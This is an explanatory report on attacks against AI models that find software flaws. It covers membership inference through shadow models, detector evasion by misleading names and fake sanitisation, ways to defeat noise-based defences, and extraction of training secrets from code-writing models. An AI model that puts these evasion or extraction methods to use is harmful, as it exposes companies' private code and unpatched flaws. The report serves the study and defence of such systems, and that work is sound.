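# What adversaries could extract from AI models that find software flaws, and how to protect those models

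## What a flaw-finding model knows and how an adversary could get it

A flaw-finding model is any AI model that searches software code for security flaws. Some are small programs that score a piece of code as safe or dangerous. Others are general language models, the technology behind chatbots, that read a whole project and run tests on it. Developers usually use these models to find and fix flaws before anyone exploits them, but an attacker could also use much of what a model has learned and the reports it produces.

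### Vulnerabilities, exploits and patches

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone break its security. NIST's *vulnerability*, an entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, is broader and includes weaknesses in security procedures and internal controls. Flaw-finding models deal with the weaknesses in code. An invented function in the C programming language contains a common one:

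```c
void save_name(const char *input) {
    char name[16];
    strcpy(name, input);
    store(name);
}
```

The function reserves 16 bytes of memory for a name, enough for 15 characters and the zero byte that marks the end of a text in C. It then calls `strcpy`, which copies whatever the user typed without checking its length. A 40-character name runs past the reserved space and overwrites whatever the program keeps next to it, an error called a buffer overflow.

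An exploit is code or input that uses a vulnerability to do what the software should forbid. An exploit for `save_name` would be a long name whose extra characters overwrite the program's record of what to do next. A patch is a change that repairs the vulnerability, here a line that rejects any name too long to fit. NIST describes a patch as a "repair job" and an immediate solution that developers often replace with a better one in the next release.

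Definitions of "zero-day" vary. NIST's *zero day attack* covers only attacks on a "previously unknown" vulnerability. In *zero-day (computer)*, from the trade publisher TechTarget, a flaw becomes an "n-day" once someone makes it public. *Zero-day (zero-hour) attack or threat*, from Virginia's state IT agency, VITA, also includes flaws "for which no security fix is available". The last definition best reflects what matters to an attacker, because a well-known flaw with no fix is as open to attack as a secret one. Here, "zero-day" therefore means a vulnerability for which no fix is available yet.

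A patch protects only the machines it is installed on. Diamond, Kerman and colleagues (2022), writing for NIST, observed that attackers regularly exploit unpatched software and that many organisations cannot or do not patch adequately, partly because patching takes resources and can interrupt the systems they depend on.

A defender's tool can serve an attacker well because both search for the same flaws. A model that finds the overflow in `save_name` finds it for whoever runs the model. But the defender has to find as many flaws as possible and then write, test and distribute a patch for each, while the attacker needs only one that is still unpatched on a machine they want to break into. A model that finds one flaw in five may therefore be enough for an attacker, even though it leaves a defender badly exposed.

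### Two kinds of flaw-finding model

A vulnerability predictor labels a piece of code, often a single function, as vulnerable or not. Liao, Keung and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing and Defending Membership Leakage in Vulnerability Prediction Models*, describe the usual design. Suppose a developer submits `save_name`. The software splits the text into tokens (names, brackets, operators) and turns each token into a list of numbers. A neural network condenses these lists into one vector, a single list of numbers that represents the whole function. A final layer converts the vector into two raw scores, called logits, one for "safe" and one for "vulnerable". If the logits are −1 and 2, a standard formula called softmax turns them into probabilities:

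p(vulnerable) = e² / (e² + e⁻¹) ≈ 0.95

The predictor labels the function vulnerable, and its confidence, the probability of the chosen label, is 95%.

Developers train the predictor on functions with their correct labels. An algorithm adjusts the weights, the numbers the model learns, to reduce the loss. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the correct label. For `save_name`, the loss is about 0.05. If the correct label had been "safe", it would have been about 3. Logits, confidence and loss are useful for auditing a predictor, and Liao and colleagues note that deployed systems often expose them.

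This kind of predictor does not point to the `strcpy` line or explain what is wrong with it. It also takes only the function as input. If another part of the program already cuts every name to fifteen characters, `save_name` does no harm in practice, but the predictor's input would not show that.

A language-model agent is a language model connected to tools, so it can run a program, read the result and choose the next step. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes agents that use conventional security tools such as fuzzers, which feed a program many varied inputs and record any that crash it. Given the codebase that contains `save_name`, an agent might search for places where the program copies text into a fixed amount of memory. It would then trace the calls backwards and find that the name comes from a web form with no length limit. To test whether the overflow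 is real, it would build the program, write a short piece of code that passes inputs straight to `save_name`, and run the fuzzer. If a forty-character name crashed the program, the agent would read the crash record and write a report with the file and line, the route from the web form, the input that caused the crash and a proposed patch.

It may also write an exploit, which CSET points out can help defenders show whether a repair works. But CSET warns that the failure of an exploit does not prove the code secure. A patch that refuses names longer than thirty characters would stop the forty-character test, but a name of twenty characters would still overflow the buffer. CSET calls this mistake "patching the exploit".

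### Four things worth taking

An adversary might want the training records. Many labelled examples of vulnerable code are public, and an attacker gains little from learning that a model was trained on one of them. Learning that it was trained on a piece of private code could be more useful. According to Liao and colleagues, developers often train vulnerability predictors on proprietary or sensitive codebases, including private repositories. Suppose a company labelled `save_name` as vulnerable and used it for training, but never repaired it in an older product that customers still run. Evidence that the function was in the training data would then point to an open flaw. Inferring from a model's behaviour whether an example was in its training data is called membership inference. A model that generates text may also have memorised the code, which means it stored the code closely enough to reproduce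 it.

The skill of finding flaws is valuable even without any such record. CSET observes that most of the vulnerabilities people discover each year are variants of familiar patterns, and that new classes are uncommon. What a model learns from one company's code therefore carries over to another's. An attacker who copied the skill could use it on any program whose code they can obtain, including programs the model's developer never examined.

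Blind spots are the kinds of vulnerable code that a detector wrongly passes as safe. A detector that always gives an answer must sometimes miss a flaw or raise a false alarm. CSET cites Rice's theorem, a result in the theory of computation, which implies that no algorithm can decide correctly for every possible program whether it contains an exploitable flaw. An attacker who learns what a company's detector misses also learns which flaws have probably survived that company's checks. An attacker who can also contribute code to the company's project could write a flaw in a form that the detector passes.

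Finally, the findings are the reports, crash records, test inputs, exploits and agent logs that the model has produced in use. They are not stored in the weights, which developers fixed before the agent opened the codebase, so an adversary who steals the weights does not get the report on `save_name`. Breaking into the company's bug-tracking system would give the adversary that report and a working test input without any access to the model. A finding enters the weights only if developers later train the model on it, at which point it becomes a training record.

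These kinds of knowledge also keep their value for different lengths of time. The report on `save_name` loses most of its value once every affected machine is patched. A blind spot lasts until the developers retrain or replace the detector. The skill stays useful as long as programmers keep making similar mistakes, even if individual programs are patched.

### Three levels of access

How much of this an adversary can get depends on how much of the system they can see. *A Survey on Adversarial Machine Learning for Code Data* (Yang, Fan and colleagues, 2024) reviews 79 papers on attacks against code models and sorts the attacks by what the attacker knows and can do. The least demanding condition is query access, where the attacker can send inputs and see outputs. The survey distinguishes services that return a score from those that return only a label. According to the survey, attacks that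 need only labels are more practical because they require less information. The number of queries also matters, because operators charge for them and can ban accounts that behave suspiciously.

An adversary could see some of a model's internal values, which is more than query access but less than possession of the model. For a vulnerability predictor, these values could be the vector that represents the whole function. Liao and colleagues suggest this could happen if an organisation shares an internally deployed model among its staff, or if a debugging interface exposes more than the final answer. Researchers often call this "grey-box" access, but the term's meaning varies. Liao and colleagues use it for an attacker who can see internal values, while Yang and colleagues use it for one who cannot see them but knows something about the training data.

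An attacker who downloads the full weights from a public site or steals them can run, study and alter the model on their own computers. The table lists what each level of access could expose. Experiments are needed to show how well each attack works on a real flaw-finding model.

| | Query access | Partial view of internal values | Full weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training records | Clues from the outputs about whether a given function was in the training data; a text-generating model may reproduce passages | The same clues, with more detail for each function | The same tests, with no query limit and no operator watching |
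| Skill | Direct use of the model, or an approximate copy trained on its answers | Possibly a closer copy, since the internal values give the copy more to imitate | The skill itself |
| Blind spots | Trial and error with altered versions of vulnerable code | Signs of which alterations move a function towards "safe" | Calculation of which alterations change the score most |
| Findings | None, unless the service gives the model stored reports to read | None, with the same exception | None, unless developers trained the model on them |

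The weights make the greatest difference to the search for blind spots. An attacker with only query access has to alter `save_name`, submit the code, look at the answer and try again. An attacker with the weights can compute the gradient, which measures how the loss responds to each small change in the input. Yang and colleagues explain why the gradient is harder to use on code than on images. A variable name, unlike a pixel's brightness, cannot change by a fraction, and many changes would break the program. Researchers get round this by calculating the ideal change in the model's number lists and then choosing the nearest permissible name. An attacker without the weights can instead train a surrogate model, a stand-in for the real one, and hope that both make the same mistakes.

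Yang and colleagues divide attacks on confidentiality into membership inference, extraction of training data and imitation of the model, all of which go through the model. Findings fit this scheme badly because a stored report is an ordinary confidential file, which an adversary can read without using the model. Even the strongest protection for the weights does not protect the report, whose safety depends on who can open the folder.

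### Attacks on detectors and leaks from them

Researchers have recognised for some time that a flaw-finding model can be attacked and can also leak information. *SoK* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025), short for "systematisation of knowledge", surveys 149 papers on AI systems that write code, find flaws in it or translate it between programming languages. It describes a "dual challenge" for flaw detection, in which attackers target the detection models and the models' reliance on sensitive codebases creates new privacy risks. Its evidence on these two problems is very uneven.

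They ran their own experiments on attacks against detectors, testing six large language models and UniXcoder, a smaller model they trained for the task, on 100 vulnerable and 100 non-vulnerable functions in C and C++. UniXcoder did best on unaltered code, with an F1 score (a measure that balances missed flaws against false alarms, where 1 is perfect) of about 0.85. The language models scored between 0.61 and 0.66, but UniXcoder had the advantage of training on the same dataset, while the language models received no examples.

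Wu and colleagues then altered the functions in ways that should not have changed the verdict. Misleading function names and fake sanitisation, which is code that only appears to make an input safe, worked against every model. For example, an attacker could rename `save_name` to `non_vulnerable` and leave the overflow in place, although that particular renaming did not reliably push GPT-4o or UniXcoder towards "safe". Averaged over the attacks, accuracy changed by about 4% for GPT-4o and about 19% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A model's score on unaltered code was a poor predictor of how well it resisted the attacks.

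These results come directly from flaw-finding models, but the models date from 2024 and 2025, and later ones have overtaken them. The language models also judged functions only by reading them, without tools. An agent that runs the code can check whether a name is misleading, because `save_name` crashes on a forty-character input whatever it is called.

Another experiment by Wu and colleagues suggests what a map of blind spots might look like. On a different dataset, the six language models flagged on average 91% of the C functions with errors in resource management but only 79% of those with pointer errors, which are mistakes in how a program refers to locations in memory. The difference between types of flaw was statistically significant in C but not in C++ or Java. Such figures could help developers decide where a detector needs help and attackers decide which types of flaw to look for.

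Wu and colleagues report much less about leaks. They write that models trained on proprietary or security-sensitive code risk memorising and leaking internal algorithms, security patches or system configurations. In support, they cite work by Ali Al-Kaswan and colleagues on memorisation and by Zhou Yang and colleagues on membership leakage, both of which concern code models in general. None of the 13 research questions in the survey's own experiments tests whether a detector leaks its training data.

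The closest experiment showed language models either a vulnerable function or its patched version and asked for a new function in the same style. The new code was vulnerable in 48.7% of cases after a vulnerable example and 45.4% after a patched one, and the difference was not statistically significant for any model. The experiment tested whether models repeat a flaw from their prompt, not whether they reveal one from their training data. Wu and colleagues list privacy among the field's open problems. They ask how detectors could work on a company's code without leaking its secrets, and what differential privacy could contribute. Differential privacy is a training guarantee that limits how much any one record can change the resulting model.

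## Testing whether a vulnerability predictor reveals its training code

Liao and colleagues directly tested whether a vulnerability predictor reveals which code it was trained on, something Wu and colleagues' survey could only infer from other code models. They call their work the first comprehensive analysis of membership inference on such predictors. That claim holds only for predictors, because *Gotcha! This Model Uses My Code!* (2023) had already attacked code completion models and reported an AUC of 0.98. AUC is the chance that an attack scores a randomly chosen member of the training set above a randomly chosen non-member, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. An attacker can compare the code a completion model writes with the original, but a predictor returns only a label and some numbers.

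Through membership inference, an attacker learns only whether the model was trained on code the attacker already has, which is less than they would get by recovering the training text itself. According to *Traces of Memorisation in Large Language Models for Code* (2023), NIST still counts it as a violation of the training data's confidentiality.

### How a shadow model works

The attack relies on overfitting, the tendency of a model to fit its training examples better than new ones. An attacker does not know which functions the developers used to train their predictor, so the attacker measures this difference in a shadow model, a predictor they train themselves.

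Liao and colleagues divided 22,000 functions into two halves with no function in common. One half represented a company's private code and the other represented the attacker's own collection. For each half, they trained a predictor of the same design on some of the functions (the members) and held back the rest (the non-members). The company's predictor was the target, and the attacker's was the shadow model. They then ran the attacker's functions through the shadow model and labeled each set of outputs "member" or "non-member", depending on whether the function had been used to train it. With these labeled outputs, they trained another network, the attack model, to tell the two groups apart. Finally, they gave the attack model the target's outputs. If the target's outputs for `save_name` looked like the shadow model's outputs for its own training functions, the attack model would classify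 `save_name` as a member.

This attacker needs code similar to the company's, but none of the company's own code. *Gotcha!* assumed an attacker with more access, because it trained its shadow model on a known subset of the target's training data, according to *Keep Evaluation Fair* (2026).

The experiment targeted three models, BiLSTM, BiGRU and CodeBERT. BiLSTM and BiGRU are recurrent networks, which read a function token by token in both directions and keep a running summary. CodeBERT is a transformer, which relates all the tokens to one another. Its developers trained it on code and documentation, and Liao and colleagues then adapted it to finding flaws. All three are vulnerability predictors in the strict sense, so the experiment gives direct evidence about that kind of flaw-finding model, but it does not cover language-model agents.

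Of the 22,000 functions, 20,000 came from SARD, a NIST collection. These were synthetic C and C++ examples written to illustrate known types of flaw. The other 2,000 came from real software with entries in the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), NIST's public catalogue.

### Which outputs leaked most

Liao and colleagues gave their attack models eight combinations of the predictor's outputs. Six used only what a query might return, and the other two added the embedding, the predictor's internal vector for the function. The table gives the AUC for the simpler of the two attack models, a small feed-forward network. The other, a convolutional network, produced the same pattern.

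| Outputs the attacker sees | BiLSTM | BiGRU | CodeBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.521 | 0.496 | 0.501 |
| Loss | 0.634 | 0.469 | 0.726 |
| Logits | 0.512 | 0.488 | 0.502 |
| Logits and confidence | 0.515 | 0.516 | 0.509 |
| Logits and loss | 1.000 | 0.989 | 0.997 |
| Logits, confidence and loss | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.995 |
| Embedding and logits | 0.480 | 0.512 | 0.490 |
| Embedding, logits and loss | 0.997 | 0.999 | 0.993 |

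Confidence did not help identify training code because it was close to 1 for almost every function. Loss alone gave a weak signal for two of the predictors. Every combination of logits with loss identified training code almost perfectly, while every combination without loss performed close to chance. Adding the embedding made no visible difference, although an attacker needs deeper access to get it. Liao and colleagues conclude that weak signals in the logits and the loss interact, and that a neural network can detect the joint pattern.

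That explanation is hard to reconcile with how loss works. When a predictor has only two labels, the loss adds only one thing to the logits, which is the correct label, and this attacker already knows it. When the predictor is right about a function, the logits also show the correct label, because it has the higher logit. The loss should therefore help mainly with functions that the predictor gets wrong. Liao and colleagues report high accuracy for all three predictors, so there are too few of these functions to raise the attack from guessing to near-certainty.

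Either the attack models missed a pattern in the logits, or the recorded losses contained something besides the ordinary loss. The size of the losses suggests the second explanation. The median was 5.85 for BiGRU's members and 6.63 for CodeBERT's, while a predictor that gave each label a 50% chance would have a loss of 0.69. A loss of 6 means the predictor gave the correct label a probability of about 0.25%, which an accurate predictor cannot do on a typical function. The paper does not explain these values. Recalculating the losses from the logits and repeating the attack could show which explanation is correct, and the near-perfect scores are provisional until then.

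The description of the data also has gaps. Liao and colleagues say that they used equal numbers of members and non-members, with a balance of vulnerable and safe functions in each group. But they also report 8,757 vulnerable and 13,243 other functions, and a 7:3 split between training and test data. An attack that called every function a member scored exactly 50%, which suggests that the final test did use equal numbers of members and non-members. The researchers may have discarded functions to make the numbers equal, but they do not say so. If members and non-members had different mixes of vulnerable and safe functions, an attack could look successful merely by tracking those labels.

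### What a real attacker would gain

The attacker in this experiment already has the function and knows whether it is vulnerable, so they do not need the predictor to find the flaw. They learn that the company had the same function and trained on it. That could help someone who has flawed code of uncertain origin and wants to know whose products might contain it. Code owners can also use membership inference. *Keep Evaluation Fair* uses it to check whether the problems in a programming test had leaked into a model's training data.

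The attacker's collection also resembled the company's unusually closely, because both came from the same shuffled pool. The shadow model had the same design, training settings and random seeds as the target. An attacker outside a company would have to guess most of these details and use public code that might look quite different. About 91% of the functions were synthetic, and Liao and colleagues acknowledge that models may memorise SARD's repetitive templates more strongly than real code. They did not report separate results for the 2,000 real functions, which would have been a better guide to a private codebase.

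A test with equal numbers of members and non-members also makes an attack look more reliable than it would be in a search. Suppose an attacker has 10,000 candidate functions, of which 100 were in the training data. The attack correctly identifies 95% of members and wrongly accuses 5% of non-members:

- right accusations: 95% of 100 = 95
- wrong accusations: 5% of 9,900 = 495
- precision: 95 / (95 + 495) ≈ 16%

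On a balanced test, the same attack would have a precision of 95%. Some attacks in the study had similar rates. Against BiLSTM, the feed-forward attack with logits, confidence and loss had a precision of 95.8% and found 99.8% of members, which implies that it wrongly flagged about 4.4% of non-members. Among the 10,000 candidates, it would correctly flag about 100 members and wrongly flag 431 non-members, a precision of 19%. The convolutional attack on CodeBERT had so few false positives that its precision would still be about 93%, if the reported figures are accurate.

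An attacker can also require stronger evidence before labelling an example as a member of the training set. Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, therefore favour measuring how many members an attack finds at a very low false-positive rate, such as 0.1%. At that rate, the attacker would wrongly label about ten of the 9,900 non-members as members. Liao and colleagues do not report how many members are found at such a low rate, and this number cannot be calculated from an AUC.

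### Masking the scores and adding noise

Liao and colleagues propose a defence called NMID, which alters the logits and the loss before anyone outside sees them. It first masks them by replacing the highest logit with zero and cutting off extreme losses. It then adds random noise from a normal distribution with mean zero and a standard deviation of 3, 5 or 10. The predictor chooses its label from the original logits, so the label never changes.

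The defence was tested on CodeBERT against an attacker who sees logits, confidence and loss. Masking the loss, the more effective of the two masks, only lowered the AUC from about 0.99 to between 0.93 and 0.95 when used alone. Adding noise with a spread of 10 to both outputs lowered the AUC to about 0.62 and cut the convolutional attack's accuracy from 0.9959 to 0.5781, where guessing would score 0.5. By comparison, *MemGuard* (2019), an earlier defence that adds carefully chosen noise to a classifier's confidence scores, left the AUC at 0.78 against one attack model and 0.82 against the other.

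The defence doesn't affect users who read only the label, but it makes the scores much less useful. The logits for `save_name` differ by 3. If each receives separate noise with a spread of 10, the wrong label ends up with the higher score about 42% of the time. A security team with 500 warnings and time to check 50 would normally start with the highest scores, but the noise would make that order close to random. Liao and colleagues say that the defence preserves the predictor's usefulness, but they give no measurement of how useful the altered scores are. An operator who doesn't need to provide scores could stop returning them, which would hide more than adding noise does.

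The test also used an attacker who did not adapt to the defence. Liao and colleagues trained the attack model on clean outputs from the shadow model and do not describe retraining it on noisy ones. A real attacker could add the same noise to their own shadow model's outputs and train the attack model on those. If the service draws new noise for every query, they could also submit the same function 100 times and average the answers, which reduces the spread of the noise from 10 to 1.

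Adding noise only to the loss is an even weaker defense. A service does not know the correct label for newly submitted code, so it cannot calculate the loss. The attacker knows the label and can calculate the loss from the logits. In the experiment, strong noise on the loss alone protected the predictor about as well as MemGuard, but only because the attack used the noisy loss it was given.

A service that returns only labels can still reveal which functions were in its training data. The simplest attack guesses that a function was in the training data only if the predictor labels it correctly. If a predictor is right about 99% of its training functions and 93% of new ones, this attack is correct 53% of the time on a test with equal numbers of each. In *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (2020), Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues developed a better attack, which measures how much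 an input has to change before its label changes. Training examples tend to withstand larger changes. On image classifiers, this attack matched those that use confidence scores, and the MemGuard defense barely affected it because MemGuard doesn't change the labels.

NMID also leaves the predicted labels unchanged, so in principle it is vulnerable to the same label-only attack. How much this matters for code is unknown. The attack can take thousands of queries for each example, and Choquette-Choo and colleagues used small training sets on which models overfit heavily. Liao and colleagues did not test the attack, and they accept that services which return only labels would need a different defence.

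Average leakage can also be low even when a few records are badly exposed. Aerni and colleagues describe a hypothetical defence that reveals whether one particular record was in the training data but protects all the others perfectly. Averaged over a large dataset, it would look almost flawless, although it gives the owner of that record no protection. When they attacked the most exposed examples in five published defences for image classifiers, adapting the attack to each defence, they found about ten times as much leakage as the original evaluations had. NMID was not among the five, but its AUC of 0.62 is also an average, so an attacker could still be able to identify a few unusual training functions with confidence. Those may well be the functions that a company most wants to keep private.

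None of this protection remains if someone steals the weights. NMID is a wrapper around the predictor, so a thief can run the predictor without the wrapper and read the original logits. MemGuard likewise addresses only attackers with query access and leaves attackers with the weights to future work.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy works on the training instead of the outputs, so its protection is already in the weights when a thief takes them. Humphries, Rafuse and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Membership Inference Attacks under Data Dependencies*, give the standard definition. Take two training sets, S and S′, that differ in one record. A training algorithm A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set R of possible trained models,

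Pr[A(S) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(S′) ∈ R] + δ

Replacing one record can multiply the probability of any training outcome by at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ. The factor is about 1.1 at ε = 0.1 and about 2.7 at ε = 1. Developers usually set δ below one divided by the number of records.

The usual method is DP-SGD, a modified form of ordinary training. In each step, the algorithm calculates how each example would change the weights and shrinks any change above a fixed limit. It then averages the changes and adds random noise. The limit stops any single function from changing the weights too much, and the noise hides the change it still makes. An accounting procedure adds up the privacy lost over all the steps.

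The definition puts a ceiling on membership inference. Let T be the attack's true-positive rate and F its false-positive rate. If δ is small enough to ignore, the definition implies two inequalities, one for the verdict "member" and one for "non-member":

T ≤ e^ε · F and 1 − F ≤ e^ε · (1 − T)

Adding the two and rearranging gives

T − F ≤ (e^ε − 1) / (e^ε + 1)

Humphries and colleagues prove this bound, including the term for δ. At ε = 0.1, the bound is about 0.05, so an attack can do only slightly better than guessing. It rises to about 0.46 at ε = 1 and above 0.999 at ε = 10, where it provides no useful guarantee.

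The first inequality also limits the search among 10,000 candidates. With ε = 1 and a false-positive rate of 5%, an attack can find at most 13.6% of the members. At that limit, it would correctly flag about 14 members and wrongly flag 495 non-members. Its precision would be below 3%, compared with 1% for choosing candidates at random.

Liao and colleagues did not test DP-SGD because it requires retraining and can make a classifier less accurate. Aerni and colleagues agree that guarantees near ε = 1 reduce accuracy on many tasks. But they also tried DP-SGD with so little noise that the formal guarantee became meaningless. At similar accuracy, it still protected training images better than all five defences they examined. Comparing NMID with low-noise DP-SGD in the same way on a vulnerability predictor would show whether NMID is worth using.

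Catal, Rani and Gall (2025) provide the closest evidence on code in *Towards Privacy-Preserving Code Generation*. They fine-tuned six code-writing models on 25 Python projects, with and without differential privacy. Even at ε = 0.1, they found no significant drop in performance on a standard set of programming problems. A vulnerability predictor might lose more, because six models are a small sample and writing Python functions is a different task from spotting flaws in C.

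### Repeated flaws and general skill

The guarantee covers one record at a time. If programmers copied `save_name` into ten products and all ten copies went into the training data, removing one would leave nine behind. NIST's glossary entry on *group privacy* describes the guarantee as weaker for a group, by an amount that depends on the group's size. For ten records at ε = 1, the factor e^ε becomes e^10, or about 22,000, and the ceiling on T − F rises above 0.999. To give the whole group the protection of ε = 1, the developers would have to train at ε = 0.1. They could also remove duplicates first, or treat an entire project as one record, which would require more noise.

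In practice, repeated text may be safer than this worst case suggests. Catal and colleagues' models reproduced licence notices, which appear in many files, more often than any other kind of text. This was still true under differential privacy, but the rate fell by about 70% even at ε = 10. The rate for control-flow code, such as conditions and loops, fell by only about 20%. This smaller drop is more worrying for a company with flawed code, because a missing length check is a control-flow flaw.

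Attackers can also identify training records that resemble one another without being copies. Humphries and colleagues divided census records into two clusters of similar people, trained a model on one cluster and used the other as non-members. Standard attacks identified members perfectly in some cases, even when the training was differentially private. Differential privacy still limited the influence of each record, but the model had learned what the members had in common. Code from a single company could pose the same problem if its programmers share naming habits and libraries. Liao and colleagues drew members and non-members at random from one pool, so their experiment could not show this effect.

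Differential privacy does not protect the skill of finding flaws, and was not designed to. Near, Darais and colleagues say in *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, a talk on NIST's guidance, that a privacy-preserving analysis should still reveal useful information about the population. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) objects to older ways of measuring privacy because they would count even the discovery that smoking causes cancer as a violation. The danger of copying text into a fixed space without checking its length is the same sort of general fact. Thousands of training functions support it, so a predictor learns it whether or not `save_name` is among them. Anyone who steals a differentially private predictor, or copies it from its scores, gets that knowledge and can also study the predictor's blind spots.

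### A proposal for "model confidentiality"

*Dependable Code Repair with LLMs*, a 2025 paper by Han, Kim and colleagues from a Korean-US research project, proposes a system that would find flaws, write patches and test them without human intervention. Its abstract lists "differential privacy mechanisms for model confidentiality", but differential privacy does not keep a model's weights secret or stop anyone from copying what the model can do. The rest of the paper describes the more suitable goal of keeping the training data confidential and preventing it from leaking when people use the model.

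The proposal gives too little detail to judge whether the system would achieve even that. It gives no value for ε, reports no experiment, and does not define what counts as one record. The definition matters because the system would link each piece of code to commit histories, issue reports and vulnerability descriptions, so the overflow in `save_name` could appear in the training data as a function, a bug report and a patch. If each counts as a separate record, the guarantee for the flaw as a whole is weaker than the guarantee for any single record.

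Han and colleagues also want the system to keep learning from newly discovered vulnerabilities and failed patches. That would put some of the company's most sensitive findings into the weights, possibly before anyone has repaired the flaws. They specify differential privacy for these updates too, but the privacy loss accumulates when the same record is used repeatedly. The simplest accounting method adds the losses, so twelve monthly updates at ε = 1 that all include the report on `save_name` would bring that report's total to ε = 12.

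The patch-writing model would receive some of the data, pairs of vulnerable and repaired code, as examples in its prompt rather than through training. Differentially private training does not limit what a model reveals from its prompt, so if those examples came from private code, the system would need separate controls on who can see the prompts and the answers.

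## Recovering training text from code models

A model that writes text can leak more than the fact that it was trained on a piece of code, because it may reproduce training passages the attacker has never seen. *CodexLeaks* (Niu, Mirza and colleagues, 2023) tested this on Codex, the model then behind GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types. Codex wrote code rather than looking for flaws, so the study is only indirect evidence about flaw-finding models.

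### How a model reproduces a passage

A language model writes one token at a time. It gives every possible next token a probability based on the text so far, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole passage is the product of these steps:

p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Training raises the probability of the tokens in the training text. Usually the model learns only general patterns from this, such as putting a variable name after `strcpy(`. But training can also make every token of a particular passage nearly certain once the model is given the beginning. If a model gives each correct token of a ten-token password a probability of 0.5, it will write the whole password about once in 1,000 attempts. At 0.95, it will do so about 60% of the time.

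Researchers often measure this certainty with perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) · Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁))

The perplexity is 2 for the first password and about 1.05 for the second. A low value does not prove memorisation, because a standard loop is also easy to predict. Researchers therefore also count the training documents that contain the passage. They call a string "k-eidetic memorised" if some prompt makes the model produce it and at most k training documents contain it. A password from a single file has a k of 1. A common licence notice has a very large k, and extracting it reveals nothing sensitive.

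### The 43 leaks from Codex

Niu and colleagues prepared 512 prompts that ended where personal information would normally follow, for example after the name of a password field. They built 370 from templates, took 62 from GitHub files and wrote 80 by hand. Codex continued each prompt five times, giving 2,560 responses of up to ten tokens each.

The training data was not public, so the researchers had to infer which responses came from it. They first used a form of membership inference that sorts responses by perplexity into likely members and non-members, and kept the 1,443 likely members. They then searched GitHub for each of these and kept the 124 that had between 1 and 100 matches. They excluded responses with no matches because they could not confirm them, and those with more than 100 because they were unlikely to be private. Two of the researchers then read the 124 responses and the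 matching files, and counted 43 as leaks.

The reported figure of about 8% is 43 leaks divided by 512 prompts, which assumes that each leak came from a different prompt. The 43 leaks make up 1.7% of all responses.

Of the 43 leaks, 33 were identifying details: 15 dates of birth, nine email addresses, six phone numbers, two postal addresses and one item in a mixed category. Six were private records, four of them medical. The other four were secrets: two passwords, a private key and an item of biometric data. None was a software flaw. In 30 cases, the information belonged to someone other than the subject of the prompt. Niu and colleagues found that Codex tended to reveal information about people who appeared nearby in the same file.

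The true number of leaks could be higher, because some files had probably disappeared from GitHub since Codex was trained, and the first filter may have discarded a substantial share of the real leaks. When the researchers tested the filter on StarCoder, a model with public training data, it kept 78% of the memorised outputs and 66% of the others. On another model, PolyCoder, it kept 72% and 69%, which is little better than discarding outputs at random.

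Some of the 43 may also be coincidences. A match on GitHub shows that a string exists in public code, but the model could still have made it up. There are only about 30,000 dates in 80 years, so an invented date of birth could easily match a real one. A matching private key is much stronger evidence of memorization, because a model almost certainly wouldn't produce one by chance.

### Results on newer models

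Codex is now mainly of historical interest. *Probing Privacy Leaks in LLM-based Code Generation via Test Generation* (Ge, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used both the CodexLeaks method and a new one to test five later models: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-OSS, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. Companies have since released stronger models, but GPT-4o is also one of those that Wu and colleagues tested as flaw detectors. The table shows confirmed leaks per 1,000 responses.

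| Type of information | Codex, original study | Newer models, CodexLeaks method | Newer models, new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying details | 28.2 | 16.1 | 22.6 |
| Private records | 7.8 | 2.3 | 3.9 |
| Secrets | 6.4 | 6.1 | 13.6 |

With the old method, the newer models leaked fewer personal details than Codex but about as many secrets. The two studies used slightly different categories and searched GitHub years apart, so the drop does not show that the newer models memorise less. The higher rates in the last column show how much a result depends on the attack, so a low leak rate may only mean that the tester used a poor method.

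With the new method, the GPT models refused an average of about 39% of requests and the DeepSeek models about 31%. These refusals helped, but all five models still leaked some information. An attacker would also have had trouble telling real values from invented ones. From 6,000 requests, each GPT model produced an average of about 1,490 plausible-looking values, but Ge and colleagues could confirm only 106 of them.

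### Targeted extraction

Most of the CodexLeaks prompts could be answered with anyone's personal data. In targeted extraction, the attacker has the beginning of a particular record and wants the rest. Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction*, tested this on small open-weight models with public training data. They gave each model the first 50 tokens of a passage that appeared only once in that data, generated 20 continuations and chose the one to which the model assigned the highest probability. The attack counted as successful only if that continuation matched the passage's next 50 tokens exactly.

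Success rose with model size, from about 20% for a model with 125 million weights to 51% for one with 1.3 billion and 71% for one with 6 billion. A second family of models showed the same trend. These rates overstate how often extraction would succeed on ordinary text, because the benchmark uses passages chosen to be fairly easy to extract. The trend is more informative because current commercial models are generally much larger, although their developers also add refusals and filters that the tested models lacked.

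Alternative methods of scoring the 20 continuations barely improved the attacker's choice among them. For the model with 1.3 billion weights, the best method raised success from 50.8% to 51.3%. Scores were more useful for judging whether the chosen continuation was right. With a threshold that accepted 5% of the wrong choices, the best method accepted 41% of the right ones.

Al Sahili and colleagues then fine-tuned two models on company emails, which is closer to what a business might do with its own records. They mixed 2,000 emails containing phone numbers with 14,500 others, and repeated some of the 2,000 up to five times. The attacker gave the model the text before a phone number, and the attack counted as a success only if the model produced the exact number.

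| Share of numbers recovered | One copy | Two copies | Three copies | Four copies | Five copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 33.5% | 37.6% | 68.0% | 65.2% | 73.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 44.8% | 60.8% | 87.6% | 90.0% | 94.4% |

Even a number that appeared only once in the data was at serious risk. However, training made three passes through the data, so the models processed that copy three times. The emails came from the Enron collection, which has long been public, so some of the numbers may also have been in the models' earlier training data.

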